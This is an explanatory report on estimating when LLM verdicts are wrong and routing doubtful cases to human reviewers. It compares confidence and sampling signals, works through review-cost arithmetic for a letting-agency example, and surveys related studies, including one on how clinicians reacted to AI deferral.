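The broadest comparison of one sample with several uses stated confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They compared confidence from one sample with agreement among up to eight, and also averaged the two signals. The table gives AUROCs:

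| Subjects | Stated confidence, one sample | Agreement, five samples | Agreement, eight samples | Both signals, two samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.749 |
| Law (also included in the row above) | 0.574 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.654 |

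Outside mathematics, one statement of confidence predicted errors about as well as agreement among five samples. Except in law, two samples with both signals did better than eight with agreement alone. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so many cases tie, and stated confidence separates them. If the agency's model refuses two applications on both runs, with an average confidence of 95% for one and 70% for the other, the combined scores are 0.975 and 0.85.

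The law results are a reason not to rely on confidence from one sample in the agency's kind of work. Its AUROC there was only 0.574, and even eight samples with both signals reached only 0.681. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) made a much smaller comparison, on 50 science questions, and found neither agreement nor stated confidence clearly better.

An operator can also use one rationale to decide whether to sample more. In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on medical exam questions to estimate whether a model's first answer was right. The program uses token probabilities and features of each sentence, including counts of hedges and connecting words. If it rates the first answer as doubtful, the model generates more solutions and takes a vote. This used about 72% fewer tokens than sampling several solutions every time, and average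 accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The program worked on three other sets of questions without retraining, but the researchers had to reset its threshold using labelled questions from each set.

### What each method needs

| Method | Text generated per case | Checked decisions needed | Access to the model | Likely transfer to a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of one rationale | One short rationale | Thousands, for training | Text only | Poor without retraining, since the useful words depend on the labels |
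| Entropy along one chain | One solution and about 25 short completions | None for training | Must be able to continue a half-written solution | Uncertain, since Zhao reports results only for mathematics |
| Quoted evidence with stated confidence | One answer, or two short requests | None for training | Text only | Plausible where the documents contain the evidence |
| Repeated sampling | Several full answers | None for training | Text only | Easy to apply, but much weaker in some subjects than others |

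None of these methods requires the model's internal probabilities, although Xiong and colleagues' program does. An agency using any of these methods would still need some checked decisions to set a threshold and measure how many errors the method misses.

No study appears to have compared the three single-rationale methods on the same cases. Zhao compares one of them with repeated sampling but omits the other two. Del and colleagues compare stated confidence with agreement among answers, but don't ask the models to quote evidence. Neither study measures how much the rationales differ, so it remains unknown whether disagreement among five rationales would reveal more errors than a careful reading of one.

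## How would cases be sent to people, and would review help?

A case should go to a person when the harm that review would prevent outweighs the expense of the review. A warning signal such as rationale disagreement helps estimate only the chance that the verdict is wrong. Whether to send the case for review also depends on how much harm errors cause and how often reviewers correct them, and few studies of these signals measure either. In one experiment that did observe people's decisions, clinicians missed more needed treatments when an AI system withheld its doubtful advice than when they worked without AI.

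### When a review pays

Let p be the chance that a verdict is wrong, r the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong verdict, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, the agency pays c and still loses L on the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − r)L. Review is the cheaper option if

c + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to

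p × r × L > c

Suppose a review takes £10 of staff time, a wrongful refusal costs £200, and reviewers correct 70% of errors. Review is then worth its cost when the chance of error exceeds 10 / (0.7 × 200), or about 7%. If a wrongful approval costs £1,000, the threshold drops to 1.4%. The same scatter score could therefore justify reviewing an approval but not a refusal. The agency would first need a set of checked decisions to find out how often verdicts with a given score are wrong, because scatter scores are not probabilities.

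When staff time is limited, the agency should rank cases by p × r × L and review from the top. If all errors are equally harmful and equally easy to correct, this is the same as ranking by the chance of error alone.

The next example again has 1,000 cases, 100 errors and time for 200 reviews, but now the reviewers correct only 70% of the errors they see.

| How the agency picks the 200 cases | Errors among the 200 | Errors corrected | Errors left in all 1,000 |
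|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 14 | 86 |
| With a signal that finds 45 errors | 45 | About 31 | About 69 |
| With a perfect signal | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The signal in the middle row flags 45% of the errors and 17% of the correct verdicts, which gives it an AUROC of 0.64 as a yes-or-no warning. That is close to the embedding scatter scores in Ye and colleagues' study, so the row fairly represents a modest signal. Using it to choose cases yields about one correction for every six reviews, compared with one for every 14 when the agency picks at random. The agency also pays for the extra samples on all 1,000 cases, including the 800 that nobody reviews.

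Reviewers can also overturn correct verdicts. If they do so with probability h, and each such mistake costs M, the rule becomes

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × h × M

If h were 5%, reviewers would turn about eight of the 155 correct verdicts in the signal's group into errors, reducing the net gain from 31 to about 24. Random review would correct 14 errors and create nine. If h were 8%, random review would create about as many errors as it corrected, so a weak signal and careless reviewing could together leave the agency no better off.

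### Four default actions

Wawer and Chudziak choose an action from the pattern of verdicts and reasons, without estimating the chance of error. Applied to the letting agency, their defaults would work like this:

| Verdicts | Reasons | Default action | At the letting agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Similar | Automate | Issue the decision |
| Agree | Different | Automate, but keep the varied reasons | Issue the decision and keep every reason on file |
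| Differ | Different | Seek context | Ask the applicant for a missing document, or run another round of discussion |
| Differ | Similar | Escalate | Pass the application to a person |

When the sampled rationales give different reasons for the same verdict, the system does not send the case for review by default. It keeps the reasons because different people may need different explanations of the same decision.

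Other considerations can override any of these defaults. A case goes to a person if the risk of harm is high or the law requires it, whatever the pattern. A low-risk case that would be expensive to review can go through automatically even if the verdicts differ. An agency might well class every refusal of housing as high risk. The tenancy application with five different reasons would then be reviewed, as would one with five identical reasons.

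Applied to the counts from Wawer and Chudziak's October study, the rules would automate the decision on 238 of 1,000 posts, send 127 to a person and seek more context for the other 635. Wawer and Chudziak designed the rules by hand, and they describe their first test as a sanity check on the four patterns, not a benchmark of the routing. How often extra context would settle a case is unknown.

*AgentDecept* puts records on the review list for several reasons, including differing rationales for the same label, verdicts that are not unanimous, and an average confidence below 0.8 behind the winning label. The protocol uses that confidence only for routing and does not treat it as a calibrated probability.

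### Finding out what is missing

A system has to identify what is missing before it can seek context. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) had a second model read ten sampled answers and judge whether they differed because the question was ambiguous, because knowledge was missing, or both.

One question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took office that month. Both answers were correct, but the question was unclear. Another question was about the energy changes in a battery-powered torch. Five answers started with electrical energy and five with chemical energy, which suggested that the model was uncertain about what a battery stores.

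The remedy depends on what the samples disagree about. If the agency's samples disagree about whether a freelancer has a "stable income", a manager may need to clarify the rule. If they disagree about whether the applicant still has a job, someone can ask the employer.

Nobody knows the true source of a model's uncertainty on each question, so Nan and colleagues tested the diagnoses indirectly. They reworded the questions to make them clearer and measured how far the entropy of the answers fell. For Llama 3 8B on a set of ambiguous questions, it fell by 37% where the diagnosis was ambiguity and by 24% where it was missing knowledge. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 42% and 30%. The fall was larger for ambiguity, as expected, but the gap is modest. Some of the fall in both groups would probably have happened without the rewording, because the researchers had selected questions with unusually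 high entropy, and new samples would tend to have less.

In a second test, the second model named the missing fact, and the researchers added a passage about it from the web. GPT-4o's accuracy on the selected physics questions rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama's rose only from 28% to 35%. The main comparison was with answers given without an added passage, so any relevant web page might have produced part of the gain. The researchers checked 40 physics and chemistry questions by hand and found that 23 answers were still wrong after the addition, usually because of faulty logic or calculation.

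The method would not have covered the tenancy refusal, because it applies only to questions on which the answers differ. Its entropy threshold of 0.89 would also need changing for decisions with two possible verdicts. Only votes of 6–4 or 5–5 exceed it if entropy is measured in bits, and no vote can if it is measured in nats. A second model could just as easily read five reasons for a unanimous refusal, but Nan and colleagues did not test that.

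#### Asking a person about part of a case

A reviewer may not need to judge the whole case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) broke the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A language model scored all ten, and their method chose which ones a person should score too. It gives priority to aspects where the human scores vary in ways the model's scores don't predict and where that variation affects the final decision. A large gap between the two sets of scores isn't enough, because a model that is always too generous by the same amount can be corrected with a simple adjustment, without human review.

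On up to 3,408 conference submissions, human scores on three aspects predicted the average reviewer score almost as well as human scores on all ten. Another model extracted those human scores from finished reviews, so the result is probably optimistic. Having people check only a few points would also suit an application where five rationales cite five checkable faults. A staff member might need to check only whether the employer's letter is in the file, if that fact would decide the case and the model often gets it wrong.

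### Contested cases and costly mistakes

A signal that finds cases people disagree about may be a poor guide to where mistakes do serious harm. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) showed this with a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The model assessed 142,658 online comments, each labeled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic.

Yadav compared two signals. The first, the model's native uncertainty, is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the probability the model gives to "toxic". It is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. The second, the spread across sub-questions, is the average entropy of the model's answers to six narrower questions, such as whether the comment contained a threat or an insult. The spread is high when the model is undecided on several of them.

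The spread had an AUROC of 0.750 for identifying the most contested quarter of comments. Native uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.457, slightly worse than chance.

The order reversed when the aim was to reduce the cost of wrong actions. Yadav set the cost of leaving up a toxic comment at 5, removing a harmless one at 1 and sending a comment to a person at 0.5. The share of raters who called a comment toxic served as the probability that it was toxic. Two comments show why contested cases can be poor candidates for review:

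| Share of raters who say "toxic" | Expected cost of leaving it up | Expected cost of removing it | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Raters split evenly on the first comment, but removing it costs no more than reviewing it, so review would not lower the cost. They disagree much less about the second, yet reviewing it lowers the cost by 0.33. Yadav summarised the costs over all levels of coverage in one figure (lower is better), which was 0.504 for native uncertainty, 0.542 for the spread, 0.546 for random selection and 0.417 for an ideal ranking.

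Native uncertainty did well here partly by luck. The model overestimated toxicity, so when it gave a probability of 50%, only about 24% of raters agreed. That happens to be near 1/6, the probability at which leaving and removing a comment have the same expected loss. After recalibrating the probabilities, Yadav ranked comments by the expected loss of the automatic action with the lower loss, which is the smaller of 5p and 1 − p. This ranking did as well as native uncertainty (0.505) without relying on the coincidence. It also follows the review rule more closely, since it combines the chance of an error with its severity.

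Native uncertainty did better in 12 of 15 cost settings, and the spread did better only where leaving up a toxic comment was treated as twice as bad as removing a harmless one. The calculations assume that review settles every case, which is equivalent to setting r to 1.

The spread differs from rationale disagreement because it compares answers to different questions, not repeated explanations of one verdict. It also depends on asking the right questions. Three questions about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person gave an AUROC of only 0.52. The original six did no better on the hate-speech collection that Wawer and Chudziak used. An agency could try this by asking separately about income, address history and references, but it would have to check that those questions covered what its staff disagree about.

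### Training a model to decide when to escalate

An operator can train a small model to combine several signals. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Their inputs were the probabilities behind the language model's verdict, the confidence that model stated, and two answers it could give instead of yes or no. One meant that the evidence was inconclusive, and the other that the policy did not clearly cover the case. The researchers suggest sending cases with the first answer to senior reviewers and using those with the second to revise the policy.

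The small model is a ridge regression, which gives each input a weight and keeps the weights from growing too large. It learned from about 3,500 decisions on English texts and about 800 on short videos, all with known answers. The researchers compared it with three simpler signals based on the verdict's probabilities. These are some of the AUROCs for predicting errors:

| Language model | Texts, best simple signal | Texts, combined | Videos, best simple signal | Videos, combined |
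|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |

Combining the signals helped a lot with some models on texts, barely at all with others, and sometimes made the ranking worse on videos.

The combined model could still save reviewers' time. For GPT-4o mini on texts, the test set had about 900 decisions, 150 of them wrong. The published F1 scores imply that the combined model caught 105 of those errors with 148 reviews. The simple signal that takes the least computation caught about 117 but needed 331 reviews.

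#### Counting each error once

Bachar and colleagues report that the expected cost for GPT-4o mini fell from $132 with that simple signal to $38 with the combined model. These figures exaggerate the benefit of review because the cost formula correctly leaves out the cost of each error a reviewer catches, but then subtracts that cost as well. Trusting every verdict cost $127 for 150 errors, and the researchers set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. The 148 reviews alone would therefore cost about $80, so $38 can't be the actual bill.

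Review looks less favourable when each error is counted once. If a missed error adds a loss of 1 and a review adds 0.64, trusting every verdict gives a total loss of 150. The combined model gives a total of 140, about 7% lower, with 45 from missed errors and 95 from reviews. The simple signal gives about 245, so using it would be worse than having no review.

Even the 7% assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. If they correct only 70%, the combined model's total rises to about 171, which is more than the total for trusting every verdict. The review rule leads to the same conclusion. About 71% of the verdicts sent to review were wrong. Multiplying that share by the correction rate gives 0.71 if reviewers correct every error, which is above the review cost of 0.64, but about 0.50 if they correct 70%, which is below it.

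The comparison changes again when errors cost much more than reviews. If a review costs 5% as much as an error and reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see, both methods cost about 84, compared with 150 for no review. The simple signal sends more cases to review, but the extra errors caught offset the cost of those reviews.

None of this tests rationale disagreement. Bachar and colleagues tried asking for reasoning before the verdict, but it raised the language model's confidence and made its probabilities less accurate, so they left those features out. An operator could still use their method to test rationale disagreement, by training the model with and without a scatter score among its inputs and checking whether the score lowers costs. When the researchers removed stated confidence from the inputs, costs rose by roughly 5% to 15%.

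### What happens to the cases that remain

Deferring doubtful cases makes the automatic decisions more accurate, but the overall result depends on what reviewers do with the deferred cases. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, a trained classifier sorted orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. Fixed rules then deferred a note if the classifier's confidence was low, if the text did not support the category, or if a language check found a risk.

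On 5,000 notes, the classifier was right on 71.5% when it decided all of them. With the rules in place, it decided 72.3% of the notes and was right on 84.4% of those.

| | Notes | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically | 3,615 | 564 | 16% |
| Deferred for review | 1,385 | 861 | 62% |
| All notes | 5,000 | 1,425 | 28.5% |

Confidence alone gave 80.2% accuracy at 75% coverage. The other checks therefore seem to have helped, but Ali and colleagues set up each policy separately and warn that the results don't measure what each check contributes.

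No clinician reviewed the deferred notes. Ali and colleagues assume for illustration that review would correct 70% of the errors in them, or about 603. The other 258 errors, plus the 564 in notes that were not deferred, would leave about 822 errors, or 16% of all notes. If review corrected 50%, about 995 errors would remain, or 20% of all notes.

The same classifier was right about 88% of the time on the full test set, 16 percentage points more often than on these 5,000 notes. If the notes were drawn at random from that set, as the researchers say, chance would explain a difference of only about one point. The example illustrates how coverage and accuracy trade off, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

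### How clinicians reacted when the AI deferred

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested how people handle the cases an AI system hands over. They recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states to treat patients described in an online survey. The 45 cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have any combination of three common causes. Each cause has its own treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

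Each clinician treated nine patients. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, a model scored each possible cause, and three of those six included at least one doubtful prediction. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with enough correct ones to make up about 11% of those hidden. No real warning signal would find every error, so this was close to a best case for deferral.

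The results below cover only the diagnoses with doubtful predictions:

| | No AI | Doubtful predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice did considerable harm, and withholding it undid part of that harm. Clinicians went back to giving unneeded treatments about as often as they did without AI. But they still missed 42% of the needed treatments, significantly more than the 31% they missed without AI. Their overall accuracy was 55%, compared with 62% without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

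Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral as a hint that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm that the model might or might not have predicted it. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing ones. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, the share of treatments missed was 13 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with only two points higher among experienced users. The study was too small to test that difference formally, and the experienced users also tended to be older and were more often physicians.

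The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or a change of pace could explain some of the increase. Neither would explain why unneeded treatments returned to their earlier level while missed treatments did not.

The experiment means that r in the review rule can vary for the same reviewer, depending on what the system displays. The percentages also suggest that 70% may be optimistic for hard cases. If reviewers at the letting agency were right on 55% of the applications that the model got wrong, they would correct about 25 of the 45 errors in the earlier example. At 62%, they would correct about 28. Medicine and tenancy checks are very different, so the agency would need to measure its own rate.

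### Should reviewers see the scattered rationales?

The five reasons for the tenancy refusal could save a reviewer time. The reviewer can check each one against the file, and two rationales that give different figures for the applicant's income would immediately suggest a misreading. But a list of five faults is also persuasive, because it can look like five separate pieces of evidence even though one model produced them all from one reading of the documents. The list also draws attention to the application's faults and away from anything the model overlooked, such as the applicant's savings.

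*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce reliance on the wrong answers. Rationales that contradict one another might therefore make a reviewer more cautious, while five compatible rationales might have the opposite effect because they contain no inconsistency to notice.

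Existing review processes differ in when reviewers see the model's output. The review form in *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, shows the reviewer the evidence along with two automated judges' labels, their confidence and a summary of why they disagree. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a working system in which the first reviewer labels a conversation without seeing the model's output. If the reviewer's label matches the model's, it is final. If they differ, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the model's reasoning, then decides.

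The second arrangement protects the first reviewer from the model's influence and still uses the model's reasons. It would add little work in the agency's example. Out of 200 reviewed applications, the first reviewer would disagree with the model on about 31 real errors and, at a 5% rate of mistaken reversals, on about eight correct verdicts, so roughly 40 applications would need a second review. The second reviewer could restore the eight correct verdicts but would never see the model's other 14 errors, because the first reviewer would have made the same mistakes.

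No study appears to have compared reviewers who see several differing rationales with reviewers who see one or none. Until one does, it seems safer to have reviewers record their own decision before they read the model's reasons.

### The missing field trial

Researchers do use disagreement to decide which cases a person should check, but usually it is disagreement between verdicts, not rationales. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, a 2026 review of research on student feedback, used two models to screen studies separately, and a person checked the records on which they differed. At one stage, 303 records were checked this way, of which 80 were kept and 223 dropped, while another 802 were kept automatically. The many rejections suggest that the check was useful, but they don't show how many of the 802 a person would also have dropped. The review cautions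 that agreement between models indicates consistency, not accuracy.

No preprint appears to report a field trial in which cases were sent to people because a model's rationales disagreed. Wawer and Chudziak tested their patterns on posts that people had already rated, and did not send any posts to working moderators.

A trial would need to assign cases at random to different routing methods, give each method the same number of reviews and count the errors left at the end. It would also have to check a random sample of the automatic decisions for self-consistent errors. Detecting small differences between methods would take many cases. If 22.5% of the verdicts sent to review for rationale disagreement were wrong, compared with 20% of those sent for split verdicts, a trial would need about 4,200 reviews per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the agency reviews one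 application in five, that would require about 21,000 applications per method.
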